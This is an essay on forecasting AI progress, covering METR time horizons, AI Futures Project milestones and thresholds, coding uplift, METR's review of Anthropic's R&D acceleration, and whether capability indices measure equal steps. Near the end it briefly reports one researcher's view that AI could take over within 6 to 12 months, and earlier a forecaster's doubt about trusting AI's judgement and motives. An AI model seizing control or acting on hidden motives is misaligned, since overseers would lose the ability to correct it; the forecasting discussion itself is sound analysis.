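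This evidence supports exponential growth better than it supports any particular rate. An exponential has one doubling time, but METR's estimated doubling time gets shorter when older models are excluded. Growth may have sped up once, around 2024, with horizons doubling at a new constant rate since then, or the doubling time may still be shrinking. Both possibilities fit most of the existing data points but lead to different forecasts for the next few years.

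One possible cause of a single speed-up is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures of capability, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Both fields suit this kind of training because a computer can easily check whether an answer is correct. Epoch AI found no acceleration on a fourth measure, where models work without external tools, but it had too little early data to be confident. If companies got the extra speed by moving computing power into reinforcement learning, the effect should fade once that training takes up a large share of their computing budget.

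Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce sudden jumps. Some had argued that much more reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), written that month, reports that progress had sped up somewhat, with horizons doubling about every 135 days in 2025 compared with every 185 in 2024, but without any very large jump.

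Capability growth could also slow because developers run short of computing power. Kwa and colleagues expect that slower growth in computing power would lengthen the doubling time, though better algorithms could partly make up for it.

Another reason for caution is that part of the recent growth may have been unusually easy. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A slightly better model can cross that whole range, and the post-2023 trend begins inside it, with versions of GPT-4 at about three and a half minutes. But horizons kept growing quickly above 30 minutes. METR's revised estimates are 60 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. That is a doubling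 every 3.7 months, although the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 is 170 to 729 minutes.

The main argument for further steepening is that AI now does a growing share of AI research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) studied internal data at the company that develops Claude. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, summarises its main finding in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic's capabilities advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and automation is probably the main reason the faster pace has lasted. This was measured on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, so the result is not a doubling time for horizons. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the estimate's interval as about 1.3 to 3 times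 the earlier pace. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the case.

Cotra works out how much AI must be helping researchers to double the overall pace:

1. Capabilities depend on computing power and on how efficiently algorithms use it. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast.
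2. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments stays the same, the amount of work has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so the increase needed today is larger than it was at first. Cotra's guess is about tenfold, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

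If better models speed up the research that produces their successors, each doubling could take less time than the last. The main counterargument is that as ideas get harder to find, AI has to help more and more just to maintain the faster pace. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

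An acceleration of this kind could be hard to see in METR's chart, which shows public models. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public releases could reasonably see one jump in capabilities and otherwise no change in the pace of progress, but that the faster pace is clear when Anthropic's internal models are included.

Horizons might also rise sharply because long projects can often be split into shorter tasks. Cotra points out in the March essay that it is nearly impossible to divide an hour of debugging among several people, but that teams routinely split up month-long projects. If most year-long software projects are collections of shorter tasks, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to complete projects of almost any length by dividing them up. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it,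 and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

These arguments affect the date more when the trend is extended further. Suppose the horizon again starts at 16 hours in March 2026, the first doubling takes 3.6 months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches a working month after about 11 months and a working year after 19. If each doubling takes 10% more time instead, it reaches them after 14 and 34 months. The two forecasts differ by three months for a working month and by 15 months for a working year.

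Further ahead, the two curves differ greatly. On the curve with ever-shorter doublings, infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in March 2029. Kwa and colleagues note that an AGI could technically have an infinite time horizon, which makes this result less absurd. On the curve with a constant doubling time, the horizon always stays finite, so a forecaster has to choose a finite length to count as AGI.

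## How do forecasters decide what level of performance counts as arrival?

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes its model and the values it uses, including its thresholds, and explains why when it changes them.

### What the AI Futures Project forecasts

The project splits the path to AGI into milestones. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an *Automated Coder* as AI so useful that a company developing AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the arrival of a *Superhuman AI Researcher* as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. The project's members use "AGI" to mean *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*, which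 is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The Automated Coder and Superhuman AI Researcher milestones concern an AI's ability to do AI development, not its general ability. The project forecasts them because AI that can do AI research should bring Top-Expert-Dominating AI sooner.

Both definitions depend on what a company would do if it had to choose between people and AI. In practice it can have both, so layoffs are a poor guide to whether AI has reached the milestone. A company might keep its engineers long after AI could replace them because they still add something. AI that writes 95% of a company's code would not reach the milestone if the company couldn't release anything without people to do the rest. Forecasters therefore need a measurable proxy for that choice.

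### Three years or one

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) used METR's time horizon as a stand-in for a measure of AGI. The model converts a horizon into *effective compute*, the computing power used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. A developer that uses ten times as much computing power and algorithms four times as efficient has forty times the effective compute.

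The forecaster starts by choosing the horizon that an Automated Coder would need, then extends the past relationship between horizons and effective compute to estimate how much effective compute systems should need to reach it. Finally, the model projects when developers will have that much, allowing for trends in computing power, the number of researchers and how much AI helps them. Using effective compute means that slower growth in computing power delays the projected date without changing the requirement.

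Kokotajlo at first required an 80% horizon of three years of human work. In April 2026, he cut this to one year, citing how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 was. In the same update, he moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The lower threshold probably explains less than half of that move. Kokotajlo had also shortened his estimate of the time horizons take to double, from 5.5 months to 4, after METR revised its tasks and newer models continued the fast trend. Suppose the best system had an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours in February 2026, a fifth of METR's estimate of the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6. With 2,000 working hours in a year and a constant doubling time, the waits would be as follows.

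| Required 80% horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 62 months | 45 months |
| One year | 53 months | 39 months |

Cutting the threshold brings the forecast forward by six to nine months, and the faster doubling brings it forward by 15 to 17. (Kokotajlo's own dates are earlier than these, partly because the project's model allows horizons to grow faster than exponentially.) Lifland made no similar cut to the threshold, but his forecast moved at least as far, from early 2032 to mid-2030.

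The stated reason for the cut is still troubling. Opus 4.6 was impressive, but no company would have replaced its engineers with it, so its performance couldn't establish how long a time horizon a model would need to replace them. Another forecaster could have been just as impressed and concluded that long horizons mean less than they seem to.

By August, the project's members were looking for other methods. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that they don't know what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They also say that people strongly disagree about how much faster than exponentially horizons will grow as effective compute increases, and that this disagreement alone can produce vastly different predictions.

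A finite threshold might not exist because horizons are measured on tasks that a computer can check, while much of an engineer's job is deciding what to build and whether the result is any good. For example, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI will have 50% horizons of years to decades on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need few new ideas. Yet it puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30%.

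Thomas Kwa, first author on METR's original time-horizon paper, used a share of work as the threshold instead of a task length. His simplified version of the AI Futures model, described in a February 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, has only eight parameters and gives a date of about 2032 for automating 99% of AI research and development. A share of the work is closer to what the forecast is about than a task length is, but someone still had to choose the 99% figure.

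### How much AI speeds up programmers

Lifland and colleagues' preferred replacement is *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An engineer with an uplift of 2 does in one day what would otherwise take two. The simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Uplift is 1 when AI gives no help, so subtracting one gives the true zero that a forecast of constant doubling needs.

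wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift at arrival − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The benefit (uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

The project's members lowered the threshold to 20 from 32, the median value from their full model, because the model doesn't account for the possibility that AI completes coding tasks less efficiently than people do. Using 32 instead makes little difference, but the value for today's uplift matters a great deal, as the same formula shows with a doubling time of five months.

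| Uplift in August 2026 | Arrival at an uplift of 20 | Arrival at an uplift of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | April 2030 | August 2030 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 |
| 4 | September 2027 | January 2028 |

The higher threshold delays arrival by three and a half months, whereas the highest and lowest starting values give dates more than two and a half years apart. The starting value for uplift is disputed, but the threshold is easier to defend than it was for time horizons. METR could measure the starting time horizon reasonably well, but nobody knew what length would count as arrival.

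Each of the three starting values has a basis. A METR study found uplifts between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thinks these are too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound. The value of 4 is the geometric mean of answers to an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff.

Redwood Research disputes that survey in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Taken literally, an uplift of 4 would mean that AI was as useful as having every technical employee think, write, code and hold meetings four times as fast. Redwood considers this very unlikely. In May 2026, METR also criticized the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's previous research had found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

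Output is easier to count than speed, but harder to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, engineers at Anthropic each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day as before AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in code still implies an uplift above 2 for individual researchers.

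The doubling time also comes from staff surveys. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The project's members lengthen this to about three and a half months because the model behind the later survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo lengthens it further, to five months, out of respect for researchers who have the impression that progress has been slower.

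If staff always exaggerate the benefit by the same factor, the doubling time is unaffected. But the AI Futures Project says in a footnote that the 1.25 was a median among people selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 was a geometric mean from a different survey. Some of the increase from 1.25 to 4 could come from that change in method.

The project's full model uses uplift less directly. Forecasters enter today's uplift and its doubling time, but they no longer choose the level that counts as arrival. Instead, the model assumes that the automated share of coding tasks follows an S-shaped curve and uses those two numbers to estimate the level of capability at which AI can do all of the tasks. This protects the threshold from a forecaster's mood after trying a new model, but makes it depend on the assumed shape of the curve.

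### Revenue

The project also added the annualised revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. Forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have when it had just built an Automated Coder.

Customers pay for what AI does for them, so a company can't raise its revenue simply by training for a test. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers instead of research. Lifland and colleagues adjust their estimates for these factors by intuition. For example, Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year for several years, but they assume current growth of five- to sevenfold because they expect growth to slow.

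Even the past revenue trend is hard to interpret. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Combined growth sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, even though OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year throughout and Anthropic tenfold.

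Forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is weak evidence, because the same three people supplied the guesses for every method. They tried not to look at the results beforehand, although Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

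The three forecasters still disagreed despite the similar results. In August, their median dates for an Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, who gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Lifland had moved the model's forecast later to allow for unnoticed mistakes and shortages of training data. Halstead thought coding might become limited by how far companies could trust their AI's judgement and motives, which may not improve as fast as its technical skill. All three forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

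### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A third kind of evidence is the pace of AI research. If AI is already helping AI companies improve their models faster, forecasters can measure that speedup directly instead of asking programmers how productive they feel. Until late 2026, almost nobody outside the companies had the data to do this.

METR then spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining Anthropic's internal records. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the records included the performance of released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and METR also interviewed about 15 employees. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The records also included the day each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff,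 which let METR put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

METR's estimate that the pace has doubled (range 1.3 to 3 times) applies to well-specified tasks. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though Lorica notes that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

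The public evidence for a factor of two is fairly thin. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted much of the other evidence, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR writes that much of this redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and left both METR's and Anthropic's researchers very uncertain.

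METR is a reasonably independent judge. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. But the data came from a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public, and no other team has been able to repeat the analysis.

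Anthropic has its own threshold for this measure, and the dispute over whether it has crossed it shows how hard such a threshold can be to apply. Cotra explains that under the company's safety policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when overall progress is at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but allowed that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

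METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had on 15 July may plausibly have crossed its early warning threshold. By November, the company was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra read METR's findings as showing that it already had. All of them were applying a published, numerical rule to a single company, but the uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 includes the threshold of 2, so they couldn't tell from the estimate whether the company had crossed it.

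### From a speed-up to a date

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project released new forecasts based largely on it. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. A rough calculation from METR's figures gives about 1.74 (2 to the power of 0.8).

They then used several methods to forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher, most of them simple extrapolations.

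| What the forecasters extend | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The extra speed-up that comes with each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
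| The project's full model, restricted to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

*Research taste* is skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue. It fits the milestone well because a team of AI researchers that wrote flawless code but chose poor experiments would not be worth having in place of the best people. The straight line extends the recent pace with no further acceleration from automation. Including parameter uncertainty shifts the date by two months.

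The estimate from automation levels extrapolates from a graph published by Anthropic, which shows how much of its research AI does and how independently. Mowshowitz quotes a similar extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, which projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and be close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

The two dates for the speed-up per ECI point depend on how much AI was helping staff a year earlier. If staff's reports of past uplift are accurate, the extrapolation reaches the milestone in December 2027. If AI gave no meaningful help 12 months ago, all of today's speed-up has appeared since then, so the trend is steeper and the date is July. Overstating past uplift would therefore make this forecast too late rather than too early.

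Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software alone is enough to keep progress accelerating. The forecasters infer that a Superhuman AI Researcher would come before then, in 2027.

For the last row, Lifland and colleagues kept only those possible futures from their existing model in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date among these was February 2027. The dates were later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, because this implied that AI's contribution had been growing more slowly than in most of the futures they had first kept.

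This method is the most sophisticated and perhaps the least trustworthy. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The February date therefore comes from a small and unusual part of the model's range. Lifland and colleagues accept that the model was wrong about something, but their search for the cause, which they call highly preliminary, reached no strong conclusion. A forecaster who trusted the model more could take the low probability it gave as a reason to suspect that the true speed-up is nearer the bottom of METR's range. A speed-up of 1.3 would be no more than the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

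All the dates fall between early 2027 and mid-2028, but they are far from independent because most rely on METR's estimate, on surveys of Anthropic's staff, or on Anthropic's account of its own automation. If the company's researchers overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the dates will be wrong for the same reason. Lifland and colleagues say that self-reports may be too optimistic. They also say that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they think it very unlikely that any error undermines their main conclusions. They add that most of the simple methods leave out the further acceleration that automation would cause, which biases those methods toward later dates.

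Overall, the forecasters judged that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

### What these thresholds leave out

Speed-up is more closely connected to the milestone than task length is, which is an important advantage when setting a threshold. A company that could make progress many times faster with AI than with people would have strong reason to choose the AI, but a 2,000-hour horizon on checkable software tasks has no such clear implication.

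But the milestone is a long way from AGI as most people understand it. A system could surpass every researcher at Anthropic and still be worse than a good lawyer at advising a client, because AI research takes place on computers, produces results that are often quick to check, and is the work AI companies have most reason to automate.

The project relies on its model of what automated researchers would achieve to get from there to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, and no one has yet observed a trend for that stage. Halstead's August adjustments illustrate how much guesswork this involves. Halstead capped the time from an Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI in each simulated future at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal probability, to allow for faster chip production. Halstead then gave each future a one-in-four chance of a six-month minimum to allow for unforeseen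 delays. In November, the project members' probabilities of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

People outside the project responded to METR's assessment with different forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Many other people remain sceptical.

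Measuring the rate of progress also requires a capability score, even though it might seem to replace one. If models gain twice as many points a year on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, progress is twice as fast only when a point gained by a 2026 model represents as much improvement as a point gained by a 2024 model.

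## Do equal steps on a capability scale mean equal progress?

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that no existing measure of AI is an interval scale, on which each point always represents the same amount of progress. Claims that AI is accelerating, slowing down or improving exponentially need such a scale, but Lewis thinks today's measures reliably show only which system is better.

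Lewis compares two well-known charts. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores of the best models have risen in roughly a straight line, which suggests steady improvement. METR's time horizons have risen exponentially, which looks far more dramatic. Lewis argues that the charts show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes, and that neither axis is capability itself.

Inferring capability from a score takes two inferences, one from the score to the skill the test measures and another from that skill to the ability people care about. Loose connections are enough for a ranking, as exam marks show, but judging the size of a difference requires connections almost as strict as physical laws. The connection between 100-metre times and running speed is nearly that strict, since a person who takes twice as long is about half as fast. Sprinting speed also helps in football, but a player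 who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better at football.

### Benchmark scores and chess ratings

Lewis points out that the value of a step in a benchmark score depends on the job as well as on the choice of questions. An autopilot that makes the right adjustment 90% of the time is as useless as one that does so 50% of the time, and only the last fraction of a percent matters. A system that made a scientific breakthrough on 1% of its attempts would already be transformative, and raising that rate to 2% would matter less than going from 0% to 1%.

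Chess ratings are a more promising model. In the Elo system, the chance that player A beats player B, ignoring draws, is

P(A wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

In chess's Elo rating system, a lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance of winning, whether the players are beginners or grandmasters. Equal steps therefore have a definite meaning, because each multiplies the odds of winning by the same amount. Researchers can rate AI models in the same way by treating each benchmark question as an opponent that the model either beats or loses to.

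Measuring ability by the odds of winning works for chess because being good at chess is nearly the same as winning at it. Even so, the best programs never lose to people, so their odds of winning have no upper limit, but few would call them infinitely better players. For most work, the odds of beating a competitor don't show how much better someone is. Suppose Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always hire Alice, while one who notices only differences of 50% or more will choose almost at random. Alice's odds of getting the job depend on how well the employer can judge productivity, even though the gap between her and Bob is the same.

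### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The method behind the ECI comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few months or years, and many pairs of models have never taken the same one, so researchers often can't compare them directly. The method resembles item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimates test-takers' ability and tasks' difficulty together. It has one equation:

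score = σ(α × (C − D))

The score is the model's expected result on a benchmark, from 0 to 1. C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, determines how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which METR also uses. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

For example, Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 1.77 for GPT-4o and 2.65 for GPT-5. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4o's expected score would be σ(3 × (1.77 − 2)) = σ(−0.69), or 33%, and GPT-5's would be σ(3 × (2.65 − 2)) = σ(1.95), or 88%. The equation can also convert a score into a capability, so a new model that scored 95% on this benchmark would have a capability of about 2.98.

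Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. A computer adjusts all these values together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Two models with no benchmark in common still end up on the same scale, because other models have scores on the benchmarks of both.

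The numbers on the scale are partly a matter of convention. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. So does multiplying both by 10 and dividing every slope by 10. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI's public index uses different numbers and puts GPT-5 at about 150. As with Celsius and Fahrenheit, it is therefore meaningless to call one model twice as capable as another, but the relative sizes of gaps stay the same. If models gained twice as much this year as last year on one version of the scale, they also did on the other.

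### The curve that sets the units

The gaps depend on the choice of the logistic curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a one-unit gain takes a model from 50% to 73%, the next unit takes it to 88%, and the next to 95%. The index therefore treats a rise of 23 percentage points in the middle of the range as equal to a rise of 7 near the top, although the scores themselves don't require this.

Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 50%, 73% and 95% on that benchmark. On the logistic curve, the first gap is one unit and the second is nearly two, so the pace has almost doubled. If capability instead rises in proportion to the score, the gaps are 23 and 22 points, so the pace has hardly changed.

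The two curves fit real data almost equally well. Lewis notes that Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and that the two versions explained 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation in scores. The designers of classical IQ tests also chose how to space their scores. They ranked people and then fit the ranks to a bell curve, which made the gap between 85 and 100 equal to the gap between 130 and 145.

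Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem on its own. Replacing every model's ECI score with its rank produces a similar chart, and the scores and ranks have a correlation of about 0.97. A more serious problem is that the method assumes every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape and can only be shifted or stretched. A benchmark with many easy questions and a few extremely hard ones would break this assumption, because its scores would rise quickly and then stall. If each benchmark's curve could have its own shape, the data would determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

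A stricter model, in which every benchmark had the same slope, would produce better units. Each unit of capability would multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every benchmark, as an Elo point does for the odds of winning. But the scale would then measure success at answering benchmark questions, and inferring capability from that success would be as uncertain as before.

Ho and colleagues estimate that, on the index, GPT-5 may have improved on GPT-4 by twice as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, although many people found the later jump less impressive. They suggest that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later jump seem smaller, or that sparse data made the estimates for early models unreliable. Lewis argues that the sizes of the jumps come from the statistical model's assumptions, so there was never a reason to expect them to match people's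 impressions.

### Straight lines and exponentials

A time horizon seems to avoid these problems. It has a true zero and its units are minutes of human work. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier essay, is less suspicious of benchmarks that directly estimate a real-world quantity in this way. But time horizons turn out to be closely related to the ECI. Ho and colleagues fitted an equation that converts one into the other:

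time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

Because capability, C, is in the exponent, adding a fixed amount to it multiplies a model's horizon by a fixed factor. The conversion is approximate, but it means that steady growth in C appears as exponential growth when plotted as horizon.

| Model | Capability (C) | Implied time horizon | Progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5, by capability | Progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5, by minutes |
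|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 0% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 2.16 | 30 minutes | 53% | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 100% | 100% |

o1-mini was just over halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the capability scale, but measured in minutes, it had covered about a seventh of the distance.

METR's fitted curve is the ECI equation with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty. METR also gives every model the same tasks, so the number a model completes nearly determines its horizon. Lewis finds that each additional 6 percentage points of raw score corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon.

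The spread of the tasks explains that figure. METR's tasks range from a few seconds to about 30 hours of human work, which is roughly 15 doublings. If the tasks are spread evenly over those doublings, each doubling of the horizon puts another 6 to 7% of them within reach. A model that improves from 40% to 70% of the tasks has therefore gone through about five doublings, and its horizon has grown 32-fold. The same progress can look linear when plotted as a percentage of tasks and exponential when plotted as a horizon in minutes.

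Lewis gives a reason to prefer the straight line. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to minutes, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5. This happens with any exponential, because each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it.

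The exponential may instead arise because the time a person needs grows by multiples as tasks get harder. A mathematics doctoral student might solve in an hour a problem that would take someone else weeks with textbooks, but most people wouldn't call the student hundreds of times better at mathematics. Research on human response times supports this pattern, finding that differences in ability multiply or divide the time taken. If so, steady gains in ability would produce exponential growth in the length of tasks that people, as well as AI, can complete.

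Lewis acknowledges that this could be backwards. People perceive brightness and loudness on a roughly logarithmic scale, and if they perceive ability that way too, minutes might be the truer measure. Employers who pay by the hour also have a practical reason to care about minutes, however people perceive ability. Neither argument shows that a task twice as long is twice as hard for an AI, but researchers can test whether it is.

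### How difficult are longer tasks for AI?

Nguyen and Fithian checked this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the AIs' successes and failures, then compared it with the time people needed. METR's method assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, assuming that longer tasks never get easier on average.

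The relationship is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. An AI whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both increases are tenfold. Their model also predicted the results of held-out tasks better than the version of METR's method they compared it with, on all 12 accuracy measures. Much of the gain in accuracy came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

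The reanalysis supports METR's chart in another way. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each AI's ability without converting it into minutes. When they rescaled these estimates to fit METR's axis, the points almost matched METR's. An AI's ability estimate depends on all of its tasks, so one flat stretch has little effect on it. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. Their result suggests that METR's chart is a good record of ability at these tasks, but its labels in minutes are misleading over part of the range.

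For forecasters, the unmeasured part of the range matters more. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty might flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than 30 hours. A working month is about two and a half doublings beyond that limit, and a working year is about six. Forecasts of those horizons assume that future doublings will be about as hard as past ones, which nobody has the data to check.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

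According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score rose 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and METR's time horizons grew 40% faster after October 2024. Ho and colleagues estimate that the index rose 0.35 units a year before the break and 0.69 after it. When they ran their detection method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, it still found an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the method alongside other evidence, to prompt further investigation.

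The usual explanation for the index's faster rise is reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Lewis suggests that a new kind of test, introduced at about the same time, could also explain it. From 2024, designers released many benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the areas where reasoning models are strongest. Adding these benchmarks gives those skills more weight in the index's measure of general capability, so the new models' scores would rise faster even if their broader abilities were improving at the old rate.

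The new benchmarks also separate models more sharply. Lewis calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones. Multi-step tasks have this effect. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 90% to 95% raises its chance of completing a ten-step task from 35% to 60%.

METR's task suite also combines two kinds of task. The shortest quarter are mostly single actions, and most of the rest are longer projects. Lewis finds that models' raw scores began rising faster at around 25%, which is about what a model would score by completing only the short tasks. If the longer tasks distinguish more sharply between stronger and weaker models, scores would start rising faster at that point even if capability improved steadily.

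This explanation applies more directly to METR's chart than to the ECI. The ECI gives each benchmark its own slope, which should correct for sharper tests if the model's other assumptions hold. METR's curve can't make that correction because it has a slope for each AI but none for each task. Changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passes all the short tasks it failed lowers its estimated horizon by about 25%, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. This odd result fits Lewis's account. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis can't settle whether this explanation is right, because their model also gives every task the same slope.

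Lewis calls the case far from conclusive. Even if benchmarks have become sharper, the index may have corrected for that properly, and the acceleration it shows may be real. Older benchmarks might also look less sharp only because they are too easy for most of the models in the data.

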